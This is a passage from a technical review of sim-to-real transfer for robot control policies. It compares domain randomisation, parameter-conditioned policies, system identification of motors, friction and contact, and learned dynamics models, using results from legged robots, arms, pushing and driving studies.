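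Online identification did not succeed in any real trial, and the team judged its pushing policy too dangerous to run. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the method had already failed in simulation on two tasks and mostly failed on the third. The estimator still did better than guessing. Its average error, relative to the range of its predictions, was 10.9% for reaching, 11.0% for pushing and 12.7% for sliding, compared with 25% for always guessing the middle of a uniform range. When Valassakis and colleagues replaced the estimates with random noise, the policy's return got worse on reaching and its success on sliding fell from 0.34 to zero, so the policy was using the estimates on those tasks. The main comparison has no oracle, so it can't separate the effect of poor estimates from a failure to train one policy across so many parameters.

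The probing policy's results are more informative for reaching, where it succeeded in 97% of simulated trials but only one of 21 real ones. The code that worked in simulation apparently did not work for the real arm's motion. Valassakis and colleagues also found that codes from three very different sets of parameters overlapped heavily. They suggest this is because different parameters can produce the same motion.

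Valassakis and colleagues trained policies with and without memory under four kinds of randomisation on three tasks. On the real arm, the policy without memory succeeded at least as often in all 12 pairs. They suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds may be too short to learn about the dynamics. Their result conflicts with that of Peng and colleagues, whose policy with memory successfully pushed a puck on a real arm. The difference may come from tuning, because Valassakis and colleagues deliberately allowed at most two rounds of adjustment after training, and they argue that earlier papers understate how much engineering their results took.

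### A robot that needed no randomisation

Sometimes a policy simpler than a robust one is adequate. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained walking policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed dynamics parameters. The policies trotted and paced on the real robot without adaptation. They also tolerated large errors in the simulated dynamics. The trotting robot carried an extra 10 kg and coped with an added delay of 16 ms, although the real system's delay was usually under 4 ms.

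Another team, using the same model of robot, had needed further adaptation on the real robot to produce similar gaits. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two of that team's design choices. Its policy received no direct measurement of the body's speed, and its motor controllers were much stiffer. Xie and colleagues reproduced each choice, with and without randomising mass, inertia, motor gain and delay. The table shows the largest extra mass and delay the policies tolerated in simulation, averaged over three training runs, and what happened on the robot.

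| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, standard design | 20 kg | 17 ms | Worked |
| Pacing, no speed input | 18 kg | 12 ms | Failed |
| Pacing, no speed input, randomised | 9 kg | 38 ms | Failed |
| Trotting, standard design | 9 kg | 17 ms | Worked |
| Trotting, stiff motors | 18 kg | 17 ms | Failed |
| Trotting, stiff motors, randomised | 8 kg | 41 ms | Failed |

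Without the speed input, the pacing robot could not control its sideways motion and often fell over. Training with sideways pushes didn't help. The policy was missing part of the state, which adding mass or friction to its input would not have supplied.

The stiffness problem comes from the motor controller, which turns the gap between the target angle and the real angle into a torque:

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇.

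If a foot hits the ground early and holds a joint 0.1 radians from its target, a gain of k_p = 40 adds 4 N·m of torque and a gain of 160 adds 16 N·m. The higher gain makes the leg stiffer, so it pushes against the ground instead of yielding as it would with the lower gain. Xie and colleagues saw the stiff robot kick its feet backwards when contact came at an unexpected time.

Randomisation helped the policies tolerate long delays that the real robot didn't have, but reduced their tolerance for extra mass and sideways pushes. It also reduced the standard design's top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s. Randomising only the delay was more useful and raised the tolerated delay from 17 to 32 ms on both the simulated and the real robot. Xie and colleagues conclude that engineers should randomise only the parameters that cause trouble, though other robots and faster motions may need more randomisation.

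If a test randomises the dynamics more widely than the real robot needs, the robust policy performs worse and the oracle's lead grows. Kumar and colleagues trained with ground friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, while the coefficient for rubber on concrete is around 1. Conditioning would probably have a smaller advantage over a robust policy trained on a narrower range.

### When conditioning pays

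Conditioning pays when the best action depends strongly on ξ and the policy can obtain a good enough ξ in time. The block task shows how these requirements trade off. With the usual friction and target, the right force is 5 N per kilogram. A policy whose mass estimate is wrong by a fraction e pushes with 5m(1 + e), and the block accelerates at

5(1 + e) − 3 = 2 + 5e,

so it misses the target by 5e. The robust policy applies the single force with the smallest average squared miss over two equally likely masses.

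| Possible masses | Robust policy's typical miss | Estimation error at which conditioning stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or 3.5 kg | 0.8 m/s² | 16% |
| 2 or 4 kg | 1.6 m/s² | 32% |
| 1 or 5 kg | 2.8 m/s² | 55% |

(Typical values here are root-mean-square.) An estimator has to be quite accurate just to match the robust policy when the masses are close together, but even a crude estimate helps when they are far apart. The same trade-off may explain why named parameters could help on the pendulum, where the parameter ranges were twentyfold, but fail on tasks where the estimates were poor.

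The policy also has to receive the estimate before taking the action that depends on it, and the striking arm's policy received it too late. A pendulum or a walking robot makes hundreds of similar decisions, so a slow start has little effect on its performance.

Sometimes the state already contains the information an estimator would supply, as in the windy grid world of Smirnov and colleagues. In another of their simulations, a hidden spring pulls a point towards one of four corners. Knowing the corner would improve predictions of the next state by 1.01 nats if all four corners were equally likely at every state. During random motion, it improved them by only 0.11 nats, because the point's position and speed already gave evidence of the corner. Moving the point to a random place every ten steps raised the improvement only to 0.14 nats, since the speed still gave evidence. Resetting the speed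 as well raised it to 0.47. A benchmark that resets only positions may therefore test an estimator less severely than intended.

Even when the figure is low, ξ may still be useful as an input because, as Smirnov and colleagues point out, providing it explicitly might make learning easier. A high figure doesn't guarantee a benefit. For example, two blocks of different mass move differently under the same push, but if the task is only to push them off the table, one hard push works for both.

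An engineer can check most of this with little effort by training a robust policy and an oracle in simulation before building an estimator. If the oracle performs only slightly better than the robust policy, an estimator can't help much. If it performs much better, the results above suggest trying a learned code before named parameters, because the best code kept more of the oracle's advantage on hopping, striking, walking and box pushing, and did about as well as named parameters on the pendulum.

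Named parameters are most attractive when someone can measure them in advance, as with the arm geometry that Fan and colleagues gave their policy.

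## Do a few fixed numbers describe real contact, motors and materials?

In simulation, a true ξ always exists because the simulator computes every motion from it. A real robot has a true ξ only if the simulator's equations are right. Researchers test this by measuring or fitting the parameters, predicting motion that they left out of the fit, and checking the error. Short parameter lists work best for rigid bodies.

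### Rigid bodies and payloads

Ten numbers determine how a rigid body responds to forces: its mass, the three coordinates of its centre of mass, and six numbers for how its mass is spread out. If a gripper holds a rigid load firmly, the load and the last link of the arm move as one body, so only that body's ten numbers change. Carrying a payload is therefore close to an ideal use of a conditioned policy.

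Measurements in *Towards bridging the gap* support this. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter attached a 0.5 kg weight to a single leg motor at three distances from the shaft. At the largest distance, the total inertia was almost four times that of the bare motor. Their estimates of the inertia, made from the motor's motion alone, were within 2% of the calculated value for the bare motor, 6% with the mounting arm added, and 15% with the weight on it.

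The ten numbers are not constant when the load isn't rigid. Water in a half-full canister moves as the robot walks, so the canister's centre of mass depends on the robot's recent motion.

Modelling a whole arm takes more parameters. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, used 98 for each seven-joint arm of a two-armed robot: ten for each link, and the armature, two friction coefficients and a constant torque offset for each joint. They tested the model on a 33-second recording of a person steering the robot remotely, which they had not used for fitting. Typical errors ranged from 0.35° to 2.0° in the joint angles, depending on the joint, and from 0.7 to 4.0 N·m in torque. The angles agree well partly because a position controller corrects for errors in the dynamics.

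For many tasks, this accuracy is more than enough. Yang and colleagues ran the same camera-based policies on real robots and in simulation, on 22 combinations of robot and task that included folding and handling cloth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated and real scores differed by 0.04 on average. Fitting the parameters reduced the average difference only from 0.055 to 0.044 on the 14 combinations scored both before and after, and five of those didn't change. These tasks evidently depended little on exact dynamics.

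### Motors and transmissions

A simulated motor usually has an armature, some damping and friction, and a delay. Bjelonic and colleagues model each joint as

I·q̈ + d·q̇ = sat(τ) + τ_f,

where I is the inertia, d the damping, τ the torque the controller requests and τ_f the friction. The function sat cuts the torque off at the motor's limit. They fit I, d, the size of the friction and the error in the joint sensor's zero position for each joint, and one delay for the whole robot. A robot with 12 joints therefore needs 49 numbers.

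The main alternative to a few fixed numbers is an actuator network, a neural network trained on recordings to predict the torque a motor will actually produce. Bjelonic and colleagues compared the two approaches on ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 53 kg. They estimated the 49 fixed numbers using only joint-angle sensors, from about 20 seconds of the legs swinging in the air. The manufacturer's network probably needed more torque data than its 2019 predecessor, which was trained on four minutes of recordings.

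In replays of the swinging legs, the motor model with a few fixed parameters matched the real motion more closely than the network, which was off by about 5° at one joint. On the ground, policies trained with either model did equally well, averaging about 0.85 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s. A policy trained without a motor model lost control after about three seconds.

This result strongly supports short lists, since the training didn't randomise any of the 49 numbers. Bjelonic and colleagues also used the same kind of list on more than ten other robots.

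The fitted numbers don't always correspond to physical parts. On another robot, the fitted inertia at one hip was about four times what the motor alone should have. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute the excess partly to an underestimate of the thigh's inertia and partly to software. When the motor's built-in friction compensation was on, every fit included the same extra 0.0081 kg·m² of inertia, which didn't come from any physical component. A software update could therefore change ξ even if the hardware stayed the same.

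The list is also incomplete. In simulation, ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s, but the real robot reached only about 3 m/s because its battery had hit a current limit of 32 A. Leaving out this limit made no difference at walking speed. Bjelonic and colleagues also name temperature and ageing as limitations. The resistance of a motor's copper windings rises by about 20% when they warm by 50 °C, which reduces the torque available at high speed. They suggest rescaling inertia and damping while the robot runs, but haven't tested this.

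#### What a richer motor model gains

Adding parameters doesn't necessarily remove much of the error. In the motor study by Kovalev and colleagues, replacing three fitted numbers with a network lowered the error only from 8.7 to 7.5 milliradians. When they let the optimiser choose the torque freely at every instant, the error fell to 2.9, the best any motor model could do in that simulator. The network achieved only about a fifth of that possible reduction.

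The network received only the current command, angle and speed, so part of the remainder may come from effects that depend on the motor's recent history, such as play in the gears. But freely chosen torques can fit sensor noise, so 2.9 may be lower than any real model could reach. The small model was also more dependable. It found almost the same three values in 25 runs with different random seeds, while the network's error rose to 25.5 milliradians under one training setting.

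Friction inside the joint is a likely source of error at low speed. Simulators usually combine a constant term, called Coulomb friction, with a term proportional to speed. Real joints resist more when they are at rest and less once they start to move. *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* (2024) gives a five-parameter formula for this:

friction = K_v |θ̇| + K_c + K_s exp(−|θ̇/v_s|^α),

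where θ̇ is the joint speed. K_s is the extra friction at rest, and v_s and α set how quickly it disappears. Take K_c = 0.4 N·m, K_s = 0.2 N·m, v_s = 0.1 rad/s and α = 1, and ignore the term proportional to speed. Friction is 0.6 N·m at rest and almost exactly 0.4 N·m at 0.5 rad/s. A joint that keeps moving quickly can do without the extra parameters, but one that makes small corrections around a target spends most of its time where they matter.

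Fitting a friction model that is too simple may distort its parameters in a way that hides the model's error. Bargellini and colleagues found that the first joint of their Franka arm began to move at a torque of about 0.65 N·m, but the friction formula they fitted to the arm's motion gives about 1.6 N·m for that joint once it is moving. Friction should normally fall when a joint starts to move, so the fitted value probably also compensates for some other error in the model.

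### Friction between surfaces

Coulomb's law sets the friction force between two sliding surfaces at μN, where N is the force pressing them together. Friction points directly against the motion, and μ is the same at every speed, in every direction and at every point on the surface.

Yu, Bauza and colleagues checked each of these claims in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed* (2016). A robot arm dragged a 0.84 kg steel block across four materials while a sensor measured the force.

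| Surface | Spread of μ from place to place | μ before and after 100 passes | Effect of speed, 10–500 mm/s | Effect of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delrin (hard plastic) | 0.016 | 0.16, then 0.12 | Little | Almost none |
| ABS (hard plastic) | 0.017 | 0.15, then 0.13 | Little | Almost none |
| Plywood | 0.024 | 0.28, then 0.24 | Little | Slight |
| Polyurethane (rubbery) | 0.064 | 0.29, then 0.28 | Rises to about 1.0 | Highest is 1.5 times lowest |

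The spread is a standard deviation. On the two plastics, a single μ is accurate to within about 10% from place to place, but it has to be measured again as the surface wears. On polyurethane, a single μ works only within a narrow range of speeds. A sliding block slows at 3 m/s² when μ = 0.3 and at 10 m/s² when μ = 1.0.

#### Two thousand identical pushes

The robot also pushed the block 15 cm off-centre, 2,000 times on each material. The final positions had a standard deviation of 3.4 mm on Delrin and 11.7 mm on polyurethane, and on ABS they formed at least three separate clusters. A standard simulation with uniform friction put the block 6 mm from its average real final position on plywood, 30 mm on ABS and 47 mm on Delrin.

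No value of the table's friction coefficient μ could fix this. In a slow push, the forces needed to slide the block all scale with μ, so μ cancels and the predicted path is the same on every surface. The model is structurally misspecified even for this simple task, although the friction coefficient between the pusher and the block could still change the prediction.

Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, traced most of the scatter to the direction of the push. After each push, the robot dragged the block back without fully restoring its angle, so pushes that were identical relative to the block ran in different directions across the sheet. Ma and Rodriguez fitted a curve that predicts the outcome from the block's starting angle. The table compares the curve's error with the smallest error that any model with uniform friction could achieve.

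| Surface | Rotation, uniform friction | Rotation, with direction | Sideways position, uniform friction | Sideways position, with direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delrin | 1.3° | 1.3° | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm |
| ABS | 3.2° | 3.0° | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Plywood | 4.7° | 2.1° | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm |
| Polyurethane | 4.5° | 1.1° | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm |

Ma and Rodriguez measured the curve's errors on the same pushes they used to fit it, so the errors are slightly lower than they would be on new pushes. The improvement on polyurethane is still large, and they attribute much of the remaining error on the two plastics to wear.

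For plywood, they replaced μ with an ellipse described by five numbers. The ellipse gives a friction coefficient of about 0.29 in one direction and 0.22 in the opposite direction. The friction force also no longer points exactly against the motion, so a block pushed straight can drift sideways. Five numbers are still few, but a policy can use them only if it also knows the grain's orientation relative to the block, which has to come from the state.

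### Impacts and settings that exist only in the simulator

A simulator also has to decide what happens when two bodies touch. Perfectly hard contact is expensive to compute, and *CLASH* (2026) describes two common shortcuts. One simplifies the limits on the friction force, which can leave the force pointing in the wrong direction. The other lets the bodies sink into each other slightly and pushes them apart. The simulator Drake, for example, computes the force between them as

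f = k(1 + bδ̇)δ,

where δ is how far one body has sunk into the other, k is a stiffness and b controls how much energy the impact loses.

Real materials have a stiffness, but engineers often choose k to make the simulation run fast. The contact parameters in MuJoCo, another simulator, are even less tied to the material. Two numbers called solref set the time constant and damping ratio of a virtual spring, and five called solimp set how firmly the simulator enforces contact as the overlap grows. No one can look these numbers up for acrylic or oak. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* documentation gives fallback values of 0.02 for the time constant and 1 for the damping ratio, whatever the material.

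*Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) treats solref, solimp and friction as hard to measure directly, and fits them to recorded motion. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a soft contact model needs so many settings in order to imitate different materials.

#### Tossing a cube

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) tested how well such settings work, using 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Researchers had measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting a surface until the cube slid. Acosta and colleagues then searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the tosses in each of three simulators.

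| Simulator | Best-fitting μ | Average position error | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 1.4 cm | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 2.5 cm | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 1.5 cm | 16.5° |

The predictions depended strongly on μ, but each simulator had a different best value, and none matched the measured one. Acosta and colleagues suggest that μ may be compensating for effects that each contact model leaves out. A conditioned policy learns from the simulator's friction, so if it trained in Bullet, entering the measured value of 0.18 for this cube may give it the wrong input.

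The average errors also hide occasional large ones. In some tosses the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced and came to rest on a different face.

In a favourable case from the same study, Acosta and colleagues simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot, landing from 22 recorded jumps, and looked at the 50 milliseconds around each impact. Drake and MuJoCo both reproduced the main motion, and many combinations of stiffness and damping did almost equally well. Acosta and colleagues conclude that contact parameters don't need extensive identification. The landings are a weak test of friction, though, because Cassie's feet didn't slip.

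Yang and colleagues also found that contact parameters don't transfer directly between simulators. When they moved the fitted properties of several objects from MuJoCo to PhysX, which handles contact differently, they had to adjust PhysX's contact and damping settings to reproduce three of the recorded interactions.

### Cloth, foam, sand and air

A block's state consists of a few positions and speeds, but a towel's state includes the position of every fold. Two towels of the same fabric can therefore respond differently to the same pull. Even if ξ included perfect values for stiffness and the other material parameters, the policy would still need a camera or some other source for the fold positions.

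Measuring material parameters does not guarantee an accurate simulation. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the stretching, shearing and bending stiffness of six fabrics, the elasticity of foams, and the friction and bounciness of rigid objects. They entered these values in three simulators, left all other settings at their defaults, and compared 14 kinds of simulated motion with motion-capture recordings of the real objects. No simulator was accurate for every kind of motion, and the largest errors occurred in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and foam that changed shape in three dimensions.

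Part of the error may come from the default settings, so this doesn't prove that no parameter values would fit. But it is a fair test of what happens when someone measures ξ carefully and enters it.

It makes physical sense that the errors would be largest there. A hanging cloth sags until its stiffness balances its weight, and a slow bending test measures that stiffness. When a robot flings the cloth, air resistance and energy lost inside the fabric also affect its motion, and a slow test measures neither. Similarly, a single stiffness describes foam only for small squeezes, where the force grows in proportion to the compression. Under further squeezing, the walls of the foam's tiny cells buckle and it gives way more easily, until the cells are crushed flat and it becomes very stiff.

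Sand can support a slow, flat foot almost like solid ground, then flow like a liquid when the foot pushes off hard. Its strength also depends on earlier footsteps, because each one changes how tightly the grains are packed. The A1 robot of Kumar and colleagues walked on sand without any description of it, so a policy may not need one, but that is not evidence that a friction coefficient describes sand.

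Air is easier to summarise, at least for a small drone in calm conditions. Near hover, each propeller's thrust is close to

T = c·ω²,

where ω is its rotation speed and c is a constant. Together with the drone's mass, inertia, dimensions and motor delay, c gives a short list that should predict its motion well. The list works because the air around a hovering drone flows in nearly the same way all the time. Close to the ground, in gusts or in another drone's wake, the same propeller speed produces a different thrust, so c is no longer constant.

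The turbine model of Mendez and colleagues had the same limitation. Parameters fitted to steady commands gave poor predictions when the commands oscillated.

### Tyres and road surfaces

A road surface is often summed up in one friction coefficient, but a tyre's grip also depends on how much it is slipping. When a car turns, its tyres point slightly away from the direction in which they travel, and this slip angle α produces the sideways force. A simplified version of a widely used formula by the engineer Hans Pacejka is

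F = D sin(C arctan(Bα)).

D is the largest force the tyre can produce, which depends on the road's friction, and B and C set the shape of the curve. A friction coefficient fixes only D. In gentle turns, α is small and F is roughly BCD·α, so the tyre's stiffness matters as much as its maximum grip. In a skid, the force depends mostly on D and on how the curve falls after its peak.

Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, tested whether a driving policy benefits from knowing the surface. They recorded eight hours of driving on asphalt and ice in BeamNG, a detailed but slow driving simulator, and used the recordings to train fast models of the car that take the surface as an input. They then trained policies inside the fast models and ran them in BeamNG on a 2.8 km race track with seven patches of ice. Some policies received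 the correct label, asphalt or ice, and others did not.

| Model of the car used in training | Surface label | Distance before losing control | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre physics plus a learned correction | Given | 29% of the track | 0.235 rad |
| Tyre physics plus a learned correction | Not given | 83% | 0.189 rad |
| Transformer | Given | 54% | 0.246 rad |
| Transformer | Not given | 59% | 0.068 rad |

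The correct label made the policies worse. With the physics-based model, the difference in distance was large compared with the variation over ten runs. With the transformer, the distances were too close to tell apart, but the policy without the label kept its heading much better.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the label teaches a policy to rely on how the training model behaves on ice, which differs from how BeamNG behaves. Without the label, the policy has to respond to what the car is doing, and it drives more cautiously. The earlier oracle policies faced no such mismatch because researchers trained and tested them in the same simulator. An oracle's score is an upper bound only when the training and test simulators match.

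The policies could also detect ice without an input identifying it, because they received the car's sideways speed and turning rate, which both change as soon as the tyres slip. When Gu and colleagues replaced these measurements with a single overall speed, the transformer-trained policy's average distance from its path on plain asphalt grew from 0.09 to 0.50 m.

Training on ice helped much more than the label did. Without labels, policies trained only on asphalt covered 40% of the icy track with the physics-based model and 19% with the transformer. Policies trained on both surfaces covered 83% and 59%, respectively. All of these results come from simulation, with BeamNG in place of a real car, so they don't show how well either tyre model matches real tyres on ice.

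## What happens when the real system lies outside the trained family?

When a conditioned policy fails on a real robot, its input may have been wrong, or the input may have correctly described a system unlike any in training. The simulator's equations may also leave out something that matters, in which case no input would have been right. Any of these can make a robot fall over, but they need different fixes. The table uses the 2 kg block with μ = 0.3, which needs a 10 N push to accelerate at 2 m/s².

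| Failure | Example | Does more data help? | Does a wider training range help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ is misestimated | The estimator outputs μ = 0.4, so the policy pushes with 12 N and the block speeds up at 3 m/s² | Yes, if the pushes vary enough | No |
| ξ is outside the trained range | A policy trained on 1 to 5 kg meets a 9 kg block, which needs 45 N | No | Yes |
| No ξ fits | Something drags on the block with a force that grows with speed | No | No |

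### A block with drag

Suppose a film of oil on the table adds a drag force of 2v newtons, where v is the block's speed in m/s. Friction still takes 6 N, so the real motion follows

2a = F − 6 − 2v.

The simulator's equation has no drag term. An estimator trained in that simulator, and given the right mass, can only attribute the extra resistance to friction. Its estimate is the total resistance divided by the block's weight of 20 N:

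μ̂ = (6 + 2v)/20 = 0.3 + 0.1v.

| Speed | Real resistance | Friction estimate | Policy's force for 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 8 N | 0.4 | 12 N |
| 2 m/s | 10 N | 0.5 | 14 N |
| 3 m/s | 12 N | 0.6 | 16 N |

At 1 m/s the estimate of 0.4 is physically wrong, yet the 12 N push produces exactly 2 m/s². If the policy keeps that estimate at 3 m/s, it pushes with 12 N again, but the resistance is now also 12 N, so the block doesn't accelerate. A fresh estimate at 3 m/s gives 0.6, and the policy applies the correct force, 16 N.

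Yu and colleagues argued that a model with few parameters can imitate a richer one if its parameter estimates change over time. For example, a friction coefficient that rises with speed can substitute for a missing drag term.

A single fixed estimate of the friction coefficient μ can't match friction that changes with speed. Fitting one μ to recordings spread evenly between 1 and 3 m/s gives 0.5, and more recordings only make that estimate more precise. The policy would then push with 14 N, which accelerates the block at 3 m/s² when it moves at 1 m/s but at only 1 m/s² at 3 m/s.

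Re-estimating can also produce a value outside the training range. If training covered friction from 0.2 to 0.5, the policy never trained on the estimate of 0.6, even though the real friction of 0.3 is within the range. Training over a wider range would fix this, but the equations would still be wrong.

The estimate also holds only at the current speed. Suppose the policy has to let the block coast to a stop from 3 m/s. A constant μ of 0.6 predicts that the block will slow at 6 m/s² and stop after 0.75 m. It actually slides 0.92 m, because the drag fades as the block slows. Any task that requires looking ahead has this problem, because the policy trained in episodes where friction never depended on speed.

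Delay matters less here. If the estimate is 0.1 seconds old and the block is accelerating at 2 m/s², the force is about 0.4 N too small. But the forces on a walking robot's foot can change completely within a few milliseconds of landing, and an estimate based on earlier motion would miss that.

### Telling the failures apart

An estimate that rises and falls with speed is a sign that the equations lack a term. Spotting this requires data from more than one speed, because μ = 0.4 fits the dragging block perfectly if all the data come from 1 m/s.

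Climate scientists face the same problem. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) treats structural error as detectable when no parameter values make the model's output match observations within the uncertainty of both. For the block, a single μ fitted at 1 and 3 m/s misses the measured acceleration by 1 m/s² at each speed. If the sensor is accurate to 0.1 m/s², no value of μ can fit both measurements.

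The climate method then leaves the affected observations out of the fit, because keeping them would force the parameters to compensate for an error they can't represent. This only partly works, because neighbouring regions often have a weaker version of the same error and stay in the fit. Similarly, if we dropped the block's recordings at 3 m/s and kept those at 1 m/s, the friction estimate would still be 0.4, because there is some drag at 1 m/s too.

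Sometimes the recordings can't reveal the error. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) describes a method that learns a simulator's errors from real observations whose true parameters are unknown. The method failed on a pendulum whose swings gradually shrink, when the simulator left out this damping, because the missing damping could not be distinguished from a real change in the parameters using those observations. The paper concludes that the method would need stronger information, such as some recordings with known parameters. For the block, that could mean tilting the table until the block slides, which measures friction without any drag.

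Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot lifting an object. If the torque in its arm doesn't match what the camera suggested, the robot may have misjudged the object's mass, but it may also have a poor grip or a faulty sensor. An estimator that can only output a mass will change its mass estimate in all of these cases.

How much a leftover error matters depends on the task. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* used a fit that brought the simulated arm's joint errors below 2°, but some mismatch remained. The paper found that even small control errors could make the task fail in sensitive steps, such as flipping a drawer before inserting it.

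### An estimator that beat the true values

Yu and colleagues also tested their policy on parameters outside its training range. The task was to swing up a pole on a cart. They trained the policy on poles 0.2 to 0.8 m long with an extra 0.1 to 1.0 kg at the tip. In the test, they increased the length from 0.8 to 1.4 m and the extra mass from 1.0 to 1.9 kg together, so each parameter exceeded its training maximum by up to the full width of its training range.

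The policy did much better with the estimator's output than with the true values. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator learned to vary its output over time, in effect switching between behaviours the policy already had. They say this needs further investigation.

A simpler possibility is that the estimator keeps the policy's inputs in or near the trained range. A policy given the true length of 1.4 m and mass of 1.9 kg receives values that never occurred in training, and its output could be anything. The estimator learned only from labels inside the range, so its estimates probably stay in or near it. The policy would then act as it does for the longest, heaviest pole it was trained on, which may be roughly right for a slightly longer one. Giving the policy the true values capped at 0.8 m and 1.0 kg would test this. If it then performed as it does with the estimator, there would be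 no need to assume any switching. Yu and colleagues report no such test.

The true ξ is not always the best input, which is why searching for the input that earns the most reward can work. But the test used the same simulator as training, so the equations were still right and only the values were new. Yu and colleagues left open whether their method could handle changes in quantities that ξ doesn't include.

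Dao and Fern are sceptical of relying on this kind of adaptation. They point out that the robot's data change only the policy's input, not the policy itself, so the policy is limited to the dynamics it was trained on.

Widening the training range to cover the real system tends to make a policy more cautious. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics first, randomising what remains uncertain, and testing on parameter settings held out of training.

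### A biped with a heavy load and an oily floor

A study from November 2026 compares most of these options on one robot. Dai and colleagues used the TRON 1, a two-legged robot of about 19 kg with feet that end in points, so it has very little support under it. They tested it with a 15 kg payload and on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and compared five policies:

- A policy trained with narrow randomisation, with payloads from −1 to 3 kg and friction from 0.4 to 1.2. Both test conditions lie outside these ranges.
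- A policy trained with wide randomisation, with payloads from −1 to 20 kg and friction from 0.05 to 1.5, which covers both.
- A policy with a latent code inferred from recent motion, as in Rapid Motor Adaptation, trained on the wide ranges.
- A policy retrained in simulation after the researchers had fitted the added mass and the friction to recorded motion.
- Their own method, which retrains the narrow policy inside a learned model of the robot's motion.

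The researchers trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Sim, and tested them in another, MuJoCo. Each test lasted 1,000 seconds, with a new walking command every ten seconds. The success rate is the share of the 100 commands that the robot completed without failing. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Success with payload | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
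| Narrow randomisation | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Latent code | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| Fitted mass and friction | 96.0% | 0% |
| Learned dynamics model | 97.3% | 98.7% |

The wide-randomisation policy scored zeros because it stayed stable by crouching and walking on its knees. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure, since they wanted upright walking. It is an extreme case of the caution that comes with wide training ranges. The latent-code policy, trained on the same ranges, walked upright, so information about its situation helped it a great deal. Its result with the payload varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 26 points across training runs.

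Fitting the parameters worked very well for the payload and failed completely on the slippery floor. Dai and colleagues report a fitted friction coefficient of 0.89 for the floor, when the true value was 0.25. With a coefficient of 0.25, a foot slips when its push leans more than 14° from the vertical, compared with 42° for a coefficient of 0.89. A policy retrained for the higher friction would learn pushes that make the feet slip on the real floor, which may be why it did worse than the narrow policy that had not adapted.

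In their introduction, Dai and colleagues argue against fitting parameters because the assumed equations may be unable to represent the real system, which more data can't fix. Their slippery-floor result came instead from a wrong estimate of the friction coefficient, which was one of the fitted parameters and had a definite value in the target simulator. The latent-code policy, which trained only on simulated environments from the same family, succeeded 94.7% of the time, so the family contained environments close enough to the target.

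Simulators handle contact differently, so the best friction value in Isaac Sim may not have been exactly 0.25. That could shift the estimate somewhat, but 0.89 is very far from 0.25. One possible cause is that a foot that doesn't slip moves the same way on any floor with enough grip, so many of the recorded steps would fit high friction as well as low. The recordings did contain useful information, since the learned model did well with the same data. The paper doesn't include a control that retrains the policy with the correct friction, which would have shown how much of the failure came from the estimate.

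With the payload, the fitted parameters and the learned model had nearly equal success rates. The learned model followed velocity commands more closely, with an average error of 0.24 m/s compared with 0.32 m/s, and used about a quarter less power.

On the real robot, Dai and colleagues recorded about 30 minutes of motion for each condition, retrained the policy, and ran five trials per condition. The narrow policy had failed in every trial. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five with the payload and in all five on a plastic sheet coated with oil. These are few trials, and Dai and colleagues report none for the other three methods. Trials of those methods on real oil would have been useful, because the equations themselves might have failed there. Friction on an oily surface depends on how fast the foot slides and how hard it presses, which a single coefficient can't represent.

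### Learning a model of the real robot

A learned dynamics model replaces the simulator's equations with a network that predicts the next state. The network isn't limited to a fixed list of parameters, so with the dragging block it could learn that resistance grows with speed. The model of Dai and colleagues has two parts. One predicts what the robot can measure, such as joint angles, and the other predicts what it can't, such as its forward speed and the forces on its feet. After training both in simulation, they refine only the first on real recordings. They make these recordings with 20 versions of the policy, chosen from 320 saved during training. They then retrain the policy on two-second episodes generated by the refined model.

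The model is itself conditioned on the environment through a code for the dynamics, which is learned from the simulator's parameters and then inferred from motion. Removing the code cut the success rate by 11 points with the payload and 14 on the slippery floor.

The main danger is that the model will be wrong in situations the recordings didn't cover, and that the policy will learn to exploit the error. In one test, a model trained on data from a single policy predicted that another policy would walk stably, but that policy immediately collapsed in the simulator. Variety in the recordings mattered more than volume. With the data fixed at 40,000 steps, recording 320 policies instead of one raised the retrained policy's score from 0.15 to 0.90.

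To discourage the policy from exploiting model errors, several networks predict each next state, and a penalty is subtracted from the reward when their predictions disagree. On the slippery floor, success was 93.6% with the chosen penalty, 77.6% with none and 60.4% with a penalty ten times as large. Success fell to 12.6% when imagined episodes lasted 20 seconds, because small errors in the model's predictions build up.

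This approach replaces the assumption of a complete parameter list with other assumptions. The recordings must cover the states that the new policy will visit, and the condition must stay the same afterwards. Dai and colleagues never refine the part of the model that relates unmeasured quantities to measured ones, so they also assume that this relationship is the same on the robot as in simulation.

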